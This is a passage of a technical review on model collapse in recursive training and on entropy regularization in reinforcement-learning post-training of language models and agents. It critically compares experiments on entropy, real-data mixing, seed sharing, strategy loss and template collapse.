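Later work showed that collapse depends heavily on what developers do with old data. *A Closer Look at Model Collapse* (Shi, Wu and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes several policies. Under replacement, each model trains only on the previous model's output. Under accumulation, it trains on the original data and everything generated since. That pool keeps growing, so a version that uses less compute trains on a fixed-size sample from it. Shi and colleagues report that accumulation was shown to keep the error from growing without limit under certain conditions, citing Gerstgrasser and colleagues (2024) and Kazdan and colleagues.

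These results show that even if models collapse when their data is replaced in each generation, they may not collapse on a web where old human text remains available. Some of the same researchers also argued that variance shrinks too slowly to matter much in practice. But a slow loss of variance does not rule out other damage. Shi and colleagues trained image generators on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, and replaced the data in each generation. Early generations produced new images, but later ones copied their training images, even when the process started with 32,768 real images.

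Entropy tracked this change closely. Shi and colleagues estimated the entropy of each training set from the distances between neighbouring images, and measured novelty as the average distance from a generated image to its nearest training image. Entropy had a correlation of 0.91 with the logarithm of novelty, much stronger than variance did. The generated images gathered into many tight clusters, while their overall range hardly changed. The normal distribution in the toy example cannot represent this, because its entropy cannot fall unless its variance does.

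They then selected training images to keep entropy high, and reported that this slowed the shift to copying and improved image quality. This is some evidence that an entropy-based intervention can slow gradual degradation, but the method selects data rather than rewarding the model for randomness. Where the pool includes real images, the selection may also favour them, so the benefit may come partly from real data.

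### Entropy as a warning in *Silent Collapse*

In *Silent Collapse*, Zhang (2026) tested whether a fall in entropy predicts later damage. The main experiment trained a small language model on TinyStories, a collection of short stories, and raised the planned share of generated text from zero to 100% over the first five generations. Zhang measured the model's average next-token entropy on 2,000 fixed prompts. Zhang defined hidden contraction as a fall in entropy to below half its initial value, with changes in the model's internal representations as a second criterion in unclear cases. Visible collapse was defined as a rise in perplexity to more than five times its lowest value so far, after which it never came back down.

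Across five runs, hidden contraction appeared at a median of generation 4 and visible collapse at a median of generation 6. Zhang states that contraction came first in all five, but the published quartiles imply that in at least one run collapse came first or both appeared in the same generation. The warning period between contraction and collapse also depends on the thresholds, because a fivefold rise in perplexity is a very late sign of trouble.

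Entropy would also have fallen in this experiment even without copying errors. Each model generated the next one's training text at a temperature of 0.7, which makes likely tokens even more likely, and left out the least likely tokens. Each generation therefore learned from less varied text than unmodified sampling from the previous model would have produced.

A second experiment used GPT-2, with 124 million parameters, and WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia articles. The table gives entropy / perplexity.

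| Generation | No control | 10% real data | Entropy-regulated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.48 / 30.9 | 3.48 / 30.9 | 3.48 / 30.9 |
| 2 | 2.64 / 23.0 | 1.69 / 32.9 | 2.80 / 23.4 |
| 3 | 2.12 / 25.2 | 1.71 / 34.0 | 2.63 / 21.9 |
| 4 | 1.25 / 50.1 | 1.79 / 33.8 | 2.51 / 21.5 |
| 7 | 0.87 / 130.0 | 1.98 / 31.9 | 2.55 / 20.2 |
| 10 | 0.78 / 208.0 | 2.21 / 29.7 | 2.46 / 21.0 |

In the unregulated run, entropy fell for two generations while perplexity was still improving, so entropy fell before perplexity worsened. But entropy also fell at first in the regulated run, which did not deteriorate, so some of the early fall is probably ordinary learning, as in reinforcement learning.

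Applying the TinyStories entropy criterion to these figures gives one late warning and one false alarm. In the run without control, entropy first dropped below half its initial value in generation 4, after perplexity had already doubled. With 10% real data, entropy dropped below half in generation 2, but that run recovered and ended with slightly lower perplexity than it started with.

False alarms are a known weakness of such warnings. In *Benchmarking Recursive-Collapse Warning Claims Under Matched False-Positive Control*, Mullett (2026) tested warning methods on financial-market and film-recommendation data, requiring each to raise false alarms in 3% to 7% of normal cases. No method met the requirement, including the paper's own, which never raised an alarm. Mullett did not test language-model training, so the result is a reason for caution more than evidence against entropy as a signal.

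### How far a collapsed model can recover

Zhang also took four checkpoints from one uncontrolled TinyStories run and trained each on a mixture of generated text and a little real text. The table gives each model's perplexity after this training.

| Checkpoint | 0.5% real, 400 steps | 2% real, 800 steps | 10% real, 1,600 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generation 2 | 63.9 | 51.3 | 41.4 |
| Generation 4 | 57.3 | 45.2 | 36.9 |
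| Generation 6 | 92.0 | 53.5 | 37.6 |
| Generation 8 | 123.9 | 61.3 | 38.8 |

With the smallest amount of help, the later checkpoints recovered much less than the earlier ones. With the largest amount, all four reached a similar perplexity, and generation 8 did slightly better than generation 2. The later checkpoints could therefore still recover, but they needed more help.

These figures only weakly support Zhang's conclusion that models become harder to repair before the damage is visible. Generation 4, the median point of hidden contraction, recovered better than generation 2 in every column. Recovery clearly worsened from generation 6, when a typical run had already collapsed visibly.

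### Why the entropy-regulated runs stayed stable

The name "entropy-regulated" suggests an entropy bonus, but Zhang did not add one. The method uses entropy as a signal to reduce the share of generated training text. It computes a trust value from the entropy H of the previous generation,

trust = (H / H₀)²,

where H₀ is the initial entropy and the result must stay between 0.2 and 1. The planned share of generated text then shrinks with the trust value. If entropy falls to 70% of its initial value, trust is 0.49, and a planned share of 100% becomes 49%.

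In TinyStories, the share of generated text averaged 27% under this rule and 89% without control. Zhang also compared the rule with two constant shares and with a random reordering of the trust values. Each result is the average of several runs.

| Rule for the share of generated text | Average share | Final perplexity | Final entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No control | 89% | 189 million | 0.32 |
| Entropy-regulated | 27% | 11.91 | 2.10 |
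| Trust values in random order | 29% | 11.56 | 2.06 |
| Constant | 50% | 13.72 | 2.14 |
| Constant | 27% | 10.94 | 2.11 |

The constant 27% share did slightly better than the entropy-regulated rule, and the random schedule did about as well. The stability therefore came from limiting generated text and keeping real text in the mixture. Timing the response to entropy had no measurable benefit. The constant 50% share also prevented collapse, although nobody had tuned it to match the regulated runs.

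Final entropy was nearly the same in all four stable conditions, but perplexity ranged from 10.9 to 13.7 and was worst in the condition with the highest entropy. Entropy stayed healthy in these runs because there was enough real data, and the results give no reason to expect that raising entropy directly would have had the same effect as that data.

Zhang points out that a developer would not know the best constant share in advance, and that an adaptive rule might do better when the reliability of the data changes over time. That is plausible, but neither experiment varied that reliability. Zhang also claims that the method needs no continued access to real data apart from the fixed prompts. This is hard to reconcile with a training mixture that averaged about 73% original text.

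### Fast loss from repeated random draws

Sampling error accumulates slowly, yet some experiments have found language models repeating phrases after only a few generations. *Break Step* (Liu and Han, 2026) traced one kind of fast loss to the software that generates the text. vLLM, a common program for running language models, chooses each token by drawing a random number for every token in the vocabulary and picking the token with the largest ratio of probability to random number. A developer can fix these numbers with a seed to make results reproducible. When one seed covers a whole batch of prompts, all the answers use the same random numbers at any given position.

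For a token with probability p and random number x, the average chance of being selected is exp(−x(1 − p)/p). If p is 10% and x is 0.1, the token appears in about 41% of continuations instead of 10%. If fine-tuning on that text closes half the gap, the token's probability rises to about 25%. If the next generation uses the same random numbers, the token appears in about 74% of continuations, and fine-tuning raises its probability to about 50%. After one more round, it is about 70%. If each generation uses new random numbers instead, the token's expected probability stays at 10%.

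Liu and Han separated the two conditions by running the same models under four seed rules. In each generation, a model continued Wikipedia passages, and a fresh copy of the original model then trained on 2,100 of those continuations. The table gives the share of four-word sequences that were distinct, before training and after three generations.

| Random draws | StableLM-2-1.6B | StableLM-3B |
|---|---|---|
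| Same for all prompts, repeated each generation | 0.981 → 0.152 | 0.983 → 0.051 |
| Same for all prompts, new each generation | 0.981 → 0.955 | 0.983 → 0.981 |
| Separate for each prompt, repeated each generation | 0.999 → 0.998 | 0.999 → 0.999 |
| Separate for each prompt, new each generation | 0.999 → 0.999 | 0.999 → 1.000 |

Only sharing and repetition together caused the fast loss. The difference between shared, repeated draws and separate, new ones held for seven models from five families. Sharing alone still carried some risk over longer runs, as single phrases reached 15% and 30% of samples in two chains by generation 8.

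The repeated draws also damaged the models themselves. When Liu and Han gave each prompt its own seed after three generations of repeated draws, StableLM-2-1.6B recovered most of its variety, but 46% of its samples still opened with the phrase that had previously filled every sample.

An entropy bonus would not address the cause, which is that the prompts share a seed. In the first generation, each continuation on its own follows the model's probabilities exactly, so next-token entropy looks normal even though the batch shares phrases. The bonus could counteract this repetition only after training had made those phrases more likely. Liu and Han did not test an entropy bonus. Their simpler remedy is to give each prompt its own seed.

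This explanation does not cover every fast collapse. Liu and Han found no such effect in two models at a temperature of 0.7, the setting used in Zhang's TinyStories runs. The explanation also would not apply to the method of Shumailov and colleagues, which Hodel and West describe as generating text by beam search, because beam search keeps the most probable continuations and makes no random draws. Liu and Han did find copied text in data released by Kazdan and colleagues. In one iteration, three-quarters of the rows were texts that occurred 54 to 60 times each. Their audit does not show how much this affected the published conclusions.

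### The slow drift that remains

Five of the eight models that Liu and Han studied still drifted slowly under recursive training when separate seeds removed the repeated draws. After three generations, the perplexity of the generated text, as scored by the larger GPT-2 model, was between a third higher and about twice as high as at the start.

The other three models became incoherent. Granite-3.3-2B produced jumbled words in the second generation and loops of brackets and punctuation in the third, when 93% of its samples contained a long run of symbols. Two Qwen models drifted more slowly into word lists and switches between languages. Nearly every four-word sequence was still distinct in all three models, so a monitor that tracked only this measure would have rated them as healthy.

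These results fit the claim that entropy terms do not prevent gradual degradation, but none of the runs used an entropy bonus, so they don't test it directly. Most settings also had only one chain, and all runs used the same fine-tuning recipe on models of up to 4 billion parameters.

### Fewer words, used more evenly

Diversity can rise by one measure while falling by another. Richness is the number of different words in a text, and evenness is how equally the text uses them. If one word makes up 60% of a text and four others make up 10% each, the entropy is 1.23 nats. If one of the rare words disappears and the remaining four become equally common, entropy rises to 1.39 nats even though richness falls from five words to four.

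Srivastava (2026), in *Richness Is Not Evenness*, measured both properties in GPT-2 after nine generations of training on its own text. Rényi entropies are a family of measures that includes Shannon entropy. They range from a measure that depends only on the number of distinct words to one that depends only on the most common word. Collision entropy, −log Σp², lies between these extremes. Srivastava varied the temperature used to generate training text but measured every model with the same sampler. The table shows changes from the starting model, with entropy in bits.

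| Training temperature | Distinct words | Shannon entropy | Collision entropy | Perplexity on real text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | −95% | −3.39 | −1.50 | 11.6 times higher |
| 0.90 | −87% | −2.26 | −0.89 | 7.8 times higher |
| 1.00 | −43% | +0.08 | +0.94 | 3.8 times higher |
| 1.10 | +85% | +3.14 | +4.87 | 8.1 times higher |
| 1.25 | +172% | +4.36 | +6.62 | 45.0 times higher |

At a temperature of 1, Shannon entropy hardly changed, although the text had lost 43% of its distinct words and perplexity was almost four times higher. A floor on Shannon entropy would never have taken effect. Collision entropy rose, mainly because common function words made up less of the text. The word "the", for example, fell from 4.9% of all words to 1.8%. The measured loss of distinct words depends on how much text one counts, and was 24% in the first 13,000 words.

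Higher training temperatures increased every measure in the table and made the model much worse. Drayson and colleagues (2025), whose work Srivastava describes, had already found that the variety of word sequences can rise while perplexity worsens. This happened with unrestricted sampling at temperature 1, while five other ways of choosing tokens reduced variety. The rise in variety resembles the growing randomness that Cao and colleagues measured in long generated texts, and an entropy bonus would make either problem worse.

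Fine-tuning on human text also reduced the number of distinct words and made the most common word less dominant, but perplexity improved by 40%, so the direction of these changes does not show whether a model is getting worse. Srivastava therefore recommends reporting several entropy measures for a stated amount of text, together with an independent measure of quality.

Mixing real text into training had a clearer benefit. In a related comparison of four ways to generate training text, the group with 10% real text degraded least. Its perplexity rose from 50 to 82, compared with 2,189 for the worst group, which sampled only from the most likely 80% of tokens. The group with real text also took more training steps and excluded fewer unlikely tokens than the worst group, so real data alone does not explain the gap.

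### Rare categories that keep their size

Measuring only the size of a category can also miss a loss within it. In *Predicting Rare-Mode Collapse in Recursive Generative Training from Single-Generation Calibration*, Zhang, Du and Luhan (2026) trained image generators on clothing and accessories, with bags as the rare category. After six rounds, a classifier still labelled more than a fifth of the images as bags, but the most typical bags had fallen to 57% of their original share.

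Random noise added to the generated data can make a rare category lose its typical members even as the category keeps its size or grows. The noise pushes examples of common categories across the boundary into the rare one and scatters typical rare examples away from their centre. More spread therefore does not guarantee that the original rare content is preserved.

The same average amount of added variance can also have very different effects depending on how it is spread across examples. In a two-dimensional test, each round used 128 examples, 40 of them fresh and real, and a rare category made up 5% of the real data. With moderate noise added to every generated example, the core of this category had fallen below half its original share after six rounds in 26% of chains. With stronger noise added to only a quarter of the examples, for the same average variance, the figure was 52%. The fresh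 real data in each round did not fully protect a category with so few examples.

Zhang and colleagues can forecast such failures without running every chain. They estimate how a model responds to different training sets over one generation, then combine these responses over six rounds. For nine of ten types of model, the forecast risk was off by 2.6 to 5.7 percentage points on average. For DDIM, an image-generation method, the error was 16.4 points because the core kept eroding in ways that were not visible after one generation. Gradual degradation can therefore be predicted, but only if each generation behaves much like the last.

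### Several models side by side

Most of these experiments follow a single model, but in practice many models learn from a shared pool of text. The comparison of factual claims in released models covered variety within each model's answers. Hodel and West instead varied the number of models. They divided a fixed training set among 1, 2, 4 or 16 copies of OPT-125M or GPT-2, then pooled, shuffled and redistributed the copies' output for ten rounds. They measure the group's diversity as exp(H), the effective number of models, which here equals the actual number because all the models have equal weight.

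A single model had the best average perplexity only over the first two or three rounds. Over all ten rounds, groups of four did best. Groups of 16 started badly because each model was trained on only a sixteenth of the data, but they improved with time. With a larger, 350-million-parameter OPT model, the single model collapsed more severely, and the best group size over ten rounds rose from four to 16.

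Hodel and West suggest that text that adds nothing new for the model that produced it may still help a model trained on different data. But in their design, each model in a larger group also gets less generated text per round, which may itself slow the damage. They report further tests in which data size alone did not fully explain the result.

Replacing 10% of the generated data with real text lowered perplexity, especially for the single model. Sampling at a temperature of 1 helped the single model slightly and did almost nothing for the group of 16, while a temperature of 2 sharply worsened both in the early rounds. Fresh text and differences between the models thus helped more reliably than extra randomness. The outcome was average perplexity on one fixed test set, so the experiment doesn't show whether the larger groups also preserved a wider range of claims.

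## Reports from long runs and from agents

Many of the controlled runs ended within a few hundred steps, and most of them trained models that answer each question once. Some failures appear only later in training, and others are typical of agents, which act over many turns and see the result of each action before choosing the next. In *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy*, Huang and colleagues report abrupt late falls in accuracy under five training recipes and attribute them to a loss of strategies.

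### Defining a strategy by its response to training

Huang and colleagues group rollouts by how training on one of them affects the others. Let U_i be the gradient of rollout i's log-probability with respect to the model's parameters. If an update with learning rate η reinforces rollout j with advantage A_j, the log-probability of rollout i changes by about

η × A_j × K_ij, with K_ij = U_i · U_j.

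K_ij is the coupling between rollouts i and j. Two rollouts are similar if their coupling is positive and their couplings with every sampled rollout differ by at most a fraction ε of the largest coupling. They share a strategy if they are also similar to exactly the same rollouts. This extra condition is needed because rollout 1 can be similar to rollout 2, and rollout 2 to rollout 3, without rollout 1 being similar to rollout 3.

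Here is an invented example with two proofs by induction and one by contradiction.

| Coupling with | Induction, version 1 | Induction, version 2 | Contradiction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Induction, version 1 | 10 | 9.8 | −1 |
| Induction, version 2 | 9.8 | 10 | −0.8 |
| Contradiction | −1 | −0.8 | 10 |

At ε = 0.05, couplings may differ by up to 0.5. The rows for the two induction proofs differ by 0.2, so those proofs count as one strategy and the proof by contradiction counts as another. With η = 0.01 and an advantage of 1, reinforcing the first induction proof makes the second about 10% more likely and the proof by contradiction 1% less likely.

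The definition does not include mathematical content. To check whether it matches methods people would recognize, the researchers had another model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, sort correct MATH-500 solutions by method. Solutions using different methods were weakly or negatively coupled, and those using the same method were much more strongly coupled.

### Accuracy cliffs under five recipes

The five recipes were GRPO, DAPO, GSPO, GRPO with a KL penalty and GRPO with a Jensen–Shannon (JS) divergence penalty. GSPO clips the probability ratio of a whole response instead of each token's ratio. JS divergence compares the policy and the reference with their average, and it cannot exceed log 2. All five recipes eventually collapsed on AIME 2026. The pattern appeared in both Qwen and Phi models.

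Huang and colleagues explain these cliffs with a conflict between two theorems. According to one, training soon puts nearly all the probability for a question on a single strategy. Strategies compete on an average effect over the whole training set, so a correct but specialized method can lose to a general one such as brute-force calculation. According to the other, a model with accuracy P on N test questions needs a number of usable strategies of at least the order of

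m × N^(P − γ),

where m is the smallest number of strategies per question at the start, and γ is the chance that a strategy for one question produces the right answer to another. Training reduces the number of strategies until the model can no longer sustain its accuracy.

The first theorem's scale assumptions fit ordinary settings. It requires 1/η to be much larger than the response length T and much smaller than T³. With a learning rate of one in a million and 1,000 tokens, 1/η is a million, well between 1,000 and a billion. The proof is weaker on another requirement, that the gradient U grow in proportion to T. Its lower bound shows only that the ratio of gradient size to length stays above zero during a finite run, which is true of any nonzero gradient. If the gradients of 10,000 tokens pointed in unrelated directions, their sum would be only about 100 times as large as one of them, while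 proportional growth would make it 10,000 times as large.

The second theorem may not produce the conflict. Qwen3-4B scored 43.3% on the 30 questions of AIME 2026 after GRPO. With m = 4, the value Huang and colleagues estimated, and γ near zero, the formula gives 4 × 30^0.433, or about 17 strategies. If the count adds up strategies over questions, as the notation suggests, a model with only one strategy per question still has 30, more than the formula requires. The formula also leaves out an unknown constant. The researchers found that models with 1.7 to 72 billion parameters satisfied the bound, but that does not show that a model below it would fail.

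GPQA, a multiple-choice science test, was an exception to the pattern. Huang and colleagues point out that with four choices per question, the right letter for one question is often right for another, so γ is close to 1 and the bound imposes almost no constraint. They also expect some runs not to collapse, because the concentration theorem holds only with high probability. One stable run therefore can't refute the theory. Measuring the collapse rate over many random seeds would be a better test.

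The theory predicts early concentration, within far fewer than T steps, but the sharp drops in accuracy came late. It implies that high accuracy and a single strategy cannot both last, but does not predict when accuracy should fall or how steeply.

If the explanation is right, the number of strategies in a run shrinks gradually while accuracy still looks healthy, and then accuracy drops suddenly. An entropy term could prevent the sudden drop only by stopping the gradual loss of strategies that precedes it. The experiments don't show whether an entropy term can do this, because none of the five recipes includes an entropy bonus or floor.

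### How a reward gap overcomes a fixed penalty

A third theorem explains why the KL and JS penalties failed. It models training as choosing probabilities over strategies to maximize expected reward minus β times the divergence from a reference. For any threshold below 100%, the best strategy's probability exceeds that threshold if the reward gap between the best and second-best strategies is large enough relative to β.

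The KL case follows from the softmax formula. Suppose the reference gives four strategies 25% each and the three weaker ones earn equal rewards.

| Reward gap divided by β | Best strategy's share |
|---|---|
| 1 | 48% |
| 2 | 71% |
| 5.7 | 99% |
| 10 | 99.99% |

At β = 0.001, the weight in He and colleagues' Skywork runs, a strategy that succeeds just 0.6 percentage points more often than its rivals would get 99% of the probability. But if rewards lie between 0 and 1, the gap is at most 1, so β = 1 limits the best strategy to 48% even when the others always fail. The theorem therefore rules out a fixed weight that works for every reward gap. A strong penalty can still prevent concentration, but it greatly impairs learning.

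When the reference policy is uniform, the KL penalty acts as an entropy bonus, so the same limit applies to a fixed bonus on entropy over strategies. The limit does not apply to a controller that keeps raising the bonus's weight as diversity falls, but most such controllers measure token entropy rather than entropy over strategies.

### A warning signal and a penalty on lost strategies

Huang and colleagues also propose a warning signal that training software can compute cheaply, the Mirrored Entanglement Index. For each rollout in a group, let v_i be the gradient of its log-probability with respect to the logits. The index is

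‖Σ v_i‖² / Σ ‖v_i‖².

The index equals 1 if the gradients are unrelated and 16 if all 16 rollouts in a group have the same gradient. The alarm threshold is 1.013, three standard deviations above the average for models before reinforcement learning. With gradients of equal size, 16 rollouts reach this threshold at an average cosine similarity of only 0.0009. In the GRPO run that the paper describes in detail, the index crossed the threshold early, well before its final surge and the fall in accuracy. The alarm shows that a policy has left its initial state, but it doesn't predict when the policy will fail. On a test like GPQA, it could go off even if no collapse follows.

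The proposed remedy, Mesh Learning, works directly on strategies. Before training, DeepSeek-V4-Pro writes four short prompts for each question, each suggesting a different method without calculations or answers. The policy produces a group of rollouts for each prompt. A regularizer measures how much the average log-probability of each strategy's correct rollouts has grown since training began. It applies a softmax to these growth figures to get p, then adds the penalty KL(uniform ‖ p).

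If one strategy has grown by 2 nats and three others have not grown at all, p is 71%, 9.6%, 9.6% and 9.6%. The regularizer then pushes the leading strategy's score down and the others up. If all four have grown by 2 nats, the penalty is zero, so the regularizer does not oppose learning that all strategies share. In this report's terms, it is an entropy penalty over strategies, restricted to correct answers.

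The table shows accuracy averaged over four attempts per question.

| Training method | Qwen3-4B, AIME 2026 | Qwen3-4B, MATH-500 | Qwen2.5-7B, AIME 2026 | Qwen2.5-7B, MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13.3% | 62.5% | 3.3% | 64.8% |
| GRPO | 43.3% | 81.6% | 9.2% | 69.6% |
| GRPO with KL penalty | 43.3% | 82.2% | 9.2% | 71.8% |
| GRPO with JS penalty | 40.0% | 81.8% | 10.0% | 71.4% |
| GRPO with strategy prompts | 43.3% | 81.6% | 10.0% | 69.6% |
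| Mesh Learning | 56.7% | 86.8% | 13.3% | 73.4% |

The strategy prompts alone added almost nothing to GRPO, so the balancing term seems to matter. The largest gain, 13.4 points on AIME 2026, is 16 more correct attempts out of 120. Mesh Learning also raised Qwen3-4B's pass@128 on AIME 2026 by 32.6 points, or about ten questions. With Phi-4-mini-reasoning, it beat GRPO and DAPO on four benchmarks. However, GSPO with the strategy prompts reached 85.3% on MATH-500 with Qwen3-4B, within 1.5 points of Mesh Learning.

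Mesh Learning kept accuracy stable where the other recipes collapsed. This is evidence that an entropy-type term can prevent a late, sudden fall if it measures diversity in the right place, but it does not show that a token-level bonus would have done the same.

### Template collapse

An agent can keep high entropy while its reasoning stops depending on the task in front of it. Wang, Gui and colleagues (2026), in *RAGEN-2*, call this template collapse. They write X for everything the agent has seen and Z for the reasoning it then produces, and split the total entropy of the reasoning into two parts:

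H(Z) = I(X; Z) + H(Z | X).

H(Z | X), the entropy of the reasoning given the input, measures how much the reasoning varies when the input stays the same. I(X; Z), the mutual information, measures how much the reasoning reveals about the input. Ordinary entropy monitoring tracks only H(Z | X).

Suppose an agent faces two equally likely questions and has four reasoning texts, A to D. When it uses two texts for a question, it picks each with probability 1/2.

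| Texts for question 1 | Texts for question 2 | H(Z \| X), in nats | I(X; Z), in nats |
|---|---|---|---|
| A or B | C or D | 0.693 | 0.693 |
| A or B | A or B | 0.693 | 0 |
| A | C | 0 | 0.693 |
| A | A | 0 | 0 |

Suppose an agent's reasoning is either "Let me plan each step" or "I should consider the options first", whichever of two questions it is answering. This agent has undergone template collapse. Its entropy is the same as that of an agent with separate texts for each question, but nobody could tell from its reasoning which question it was answering.

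Random changes to an agent's reasoning can raise its entropy while weakening its dependence on the question. An agent that always writes A for question 1 and C for question 2 has zero entropy given the question. If half its texts are replaced with a random choice between A and C, that entropy rises to 0.562 nats, and the mutual information between question and text falls from 0.693 to 0.131 nats. No transformation of the text that ignores the question can increase this mutual information. An agent that met an entropy floor through such noise would therefore respond less to its task.

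Wang and colleagues estimate mutual information by computing how probable each reasoning text is under every prompt in the batch. If the reasoning depends on the input, the prompt that produced it should give it the highest probability. Under complete template collapse, that prompt ranks first only by chance, 1.56% of the time with 64 prompts. The method needs no second model.

They trained Qwen2.5-3B for up to 400 iterations on tasks including Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, and FrozenLake, a navigation game. Without their remedy, estimated mutual information fell early while entropy rose, before success declined. Across runs, the best estimate of mutual information had a rank correlation of +0.39 with success, compared with −0.11 to −0.14 for the entropy measures. Mutual information tracked success more closely than entropy did, but it left most of the variation unexplained.

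### When regularization outweighs the reward

Wang and colleagues trace template collapse to prompts on which all the rollouts earn similar rewards. They prove that the gradient from the reward is at most a constant times the standard deviation of those rewards. They also measured gradients for six groups of prompts, sorted by reward variance. The reward gradient grew with variance, while the combined gradient from the KL penalty and the entropy bonus stayed flat. Regularization therefore makes up a larger part of each update on low-variance prompts. In this account, an entropy bonus can contribute to template collapse while keeping measured entropy high.

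However, the size of a gradient does not show its direction. A KL penalty's reference model also responds to the prompt, so the penalty may preserve some dependence on the input. The evidence against relying on the entropy bonus and the KL penalty is stronger than the evidence that they cause the collapse. In the experiments, varying their weights changed entropy more than mutual information, and pushing entropy too high made training unstable.

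The remedy ranks prompts by reward variance and keeps the highest-ranked ones that together account for 90% of the total variance. If eight prompts have variances of 4, 3, 2, 0.5, 0.3, 0.1, 0.1 and 0, only the first three remain. With PPO (Proximal Policy Optimization), an older algorithm that GRPO simplifies, this raised peak success from 12.9% to 28.9% on Sokoban and from 67.0% to 77.9% on FrozenLake. It made no difference on Countdown, where success was already 97.9%, and with GRPO it lowered success on FrozenLake by three points. Because these are peak scores, they don't measure how much late decline the filter prevented.

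Wang and colleagues also trained four separate Sokoban models, each on a different quarter of the prompts as ranked by reward variance.

| Prompts used | Success | Estimated mutual information | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest variance | 21.1% | 0.95 | 2.02 |
| Second quarter | 19.5% | 0.93 | 1.53 |
| Third quarter | 10.7% | 0.81 | 1.41 |
| Lowest variance | 11.0% | 0.73 | 1.87 |

Entropy was higher in the lowest quarter than in the second, although success in the lowest quarter was only slightly more than half as high. This is better evidence of cause than the correlations, because the researchers chose which prompts each model received. But prompts with low reward variance are often very easy or very hard, so selecting prompts by variance also changes their difficulty.

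In another of their tests, mutual information was also an unreliable measure of performance. Keeping every prompt but only its best and worst rollouts raised success on Sokoban from 12.9% to 16.8%, while estimated mutual information fell from 0.83 to 0.20. High reward variance can also come from chance. When the researchers made FrozenLake's moves 80% to 100% random, filtering lost its advantage.

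### Recurring surges of entropy

Entropy in agents can also rise and fall repeatedly. Li, Im and Li (2026), in *Cyclical Entropy Eruption*, observed this in ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks, and WebShop, a simulated shopping site. They trained Qwen and Llama models with GRPO and with GiGPO, a related algorithm for agents.

At first, entropy fell as the models learned to produce valid actions in the required format. It then rose sharply, fell, and rose sharply again. Li and colleagues attribute the sharp rises to successful and failed rollouts sharing most of their format and many of their actions. Because of this overlap, an update that suppresses a failed rollout can also suppress a successful one.

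For example, suppose one rollout succeeds and one fails, with advantages of +1 and −1. Suppose also that the gradients of their log-probabilities have squared lengths of 1 and 4, respectively, and an inner product of 1.5. The log-probability of the successful rollout then changes in proportion to 1 − 1.5 = −0.5, so the rollout becomes less likely even though the reward favours it. If valid, high-probability rollouts lose probability in this way, entropy rises, as the covariance formula predicts. The policy then samples more varied rollouts, which interfere less with one another. Successful behaviour recovers, the rollouts become similar again, and the cycle can repeat.

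The entropy surges made agents more likely to repeat sentences and to choose product attributes that were not on the page. Some rollouts with these faults still completed the task and earned a reward, so training reinforced the faults, which often remained after entropy fell. In one WebShop run with Llama-3.2-1B, reward dropped to zero after a surge. An entropy floor would not have acted, because entropy was high at that point.

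Li and colleagues tested their explanation with SEAL, an added loss that trains the model's internal representations to distinguish tokens in successful rollouts from tokens in failed ones. It reduced the surges and improved the average result in all 16 comparisons across four models, two algorithms and two tasks. With GRPO, WebShop success rose from 0% to 79.7% for Llama-3.2-1B and from 77.0% to 80.1% for Qwen2.5-7B. These results support the interference account, but SEAL also gives the model a new training signal at every token, which might help for other reasons.

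### A standing bonus over many turns

Xu, Zhao and colleagues argue in *EPO* (2025) that ordinary entropy regularization becomes harmful late in agent training. They trained Qwen2.5 models on ALFWorld and on ScienceWorld, a text simulation of science experiments. A task can take more than 30 turns, and the only reward is a 0 or 1 at the end.

In the paper's example, the entropy of early actions grew rapidly during the first 40 training steps under PPO, with little gain in reward. From step 40 to step 120, entropy stayed high and unstable in later actions too, and the reward levelled off. The paper's account of the early phase is inconsistent, because the abstract identifies the problem as premature convergence to low entropy, while the introduction and the training curves point to too much exploration.

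EPO adds an entropy bonus averaged over all turns and a smoothing penalty for tokens whose entropy falls outside a range around the historical average. The success rates below are for familiar kinds of tasks, averaged after convergence.

| Task | PPO | PPO with EPO | GRPO | GRPO with EPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ScienceWorld | 38.4% | 96.8% | 81.6% | 83.8% |
| ALFWorld | 72.3% | 73.4% | 63.3% | 75.8% |

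The paper's headline gain of 152% is PPO's relative improvement on ScienceWorld, by far the largest of the four improvements. With the bonus but without smoothing, success on ScienceWorld levelled off at about 50% to 60%. That was above the PPO baseline's average, but it suggests that a standing bonus alone was not enough.

In another test, a schedule that started with a stronger bonus and then weakened it lowered entropy late in training, but it performed worse than a constant bonus on every measure. This counts against the claim that the bonus does more harm than good in the later stages, because reducing it over time should then have helped. Xu and colleagues conclude that agents need steady pressure to explore, especially in the first turns of each task.

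As printed, the smoothing penalty adds the same constant for every token whose entropy is outside the permitted range, however far outside. A constant has no gradient, so this formula gives the optimizer no direction to move in. Either the code uses a different formula or the benefit of smoothing has another explanation.

### Going back to an earlier checkpoint

A developer can also leave the bonus weak until entropy collapses, then return to a checkpoint from before the collapse. Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used this approach in *Long-MDR* to train a 9-billion-parameter agent that searches the web and inspects images, with up to 75 rounds of tool use per task.

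Small losses of entropy in each round can greatly reduce the number of effective paths through 75 rounds. If every round offers 1.2 effective options and the choices are independent, there are about 870,000 effective paths. With 1.1 options per round, there are about 1,300. An early choice can also determine which sources the agent looks at later, so the agent may never reach the alternatives.

Tang and colleagues count a fall in entropy as a collapse only if it is sustained and reward plateaus too. When this happens, they restart training from the last checkpoint before the collapse, with the saved optimizer state, a stronger entropy bonus and a lower learning rate. They don't use a strong bonus from the start because the policy already explores a lot early in training, and extra pressure to explore could interfere with learning from new successes.

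Resuming from an earlier checkpoint makes sense mathematically, since an entropy bonus has only a weak effect on options that have already become very rare. In the main run, Tang and colleagues resumed from step 20, and validation scores continued to improve. But they changed the learning rate when they strengthened the bonus, and the validation test at step 25 allowed 75 rounds of tool use, so the improvement can't be credited to the bonus alone. That test also came only five steps after the restart, too early to show whether the recovery lasted.

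### A practitioner's sequence of runs

Verma's 2026 book, *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training: What Broke & Why*, describes five successive attempts, on one or a few GPUs, to stabilize a search agent. Entropy collapsed in the first version and exploded in the second and third. In the fourth, loosening the upper clipping limit was not enough by itself. The fifth used Clip-Cov, and entropy oscillated in progressively smaller swings.

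This case report deserves less weight than a controlled comparison. Verma chose each version after seeing the previous one fail, so the sequence does not isolate the effect of each change. The report is still a useful independent example of how a fix for low entropy can lead to the opposite failure, as fixed bonuses did in the Skywork runs.

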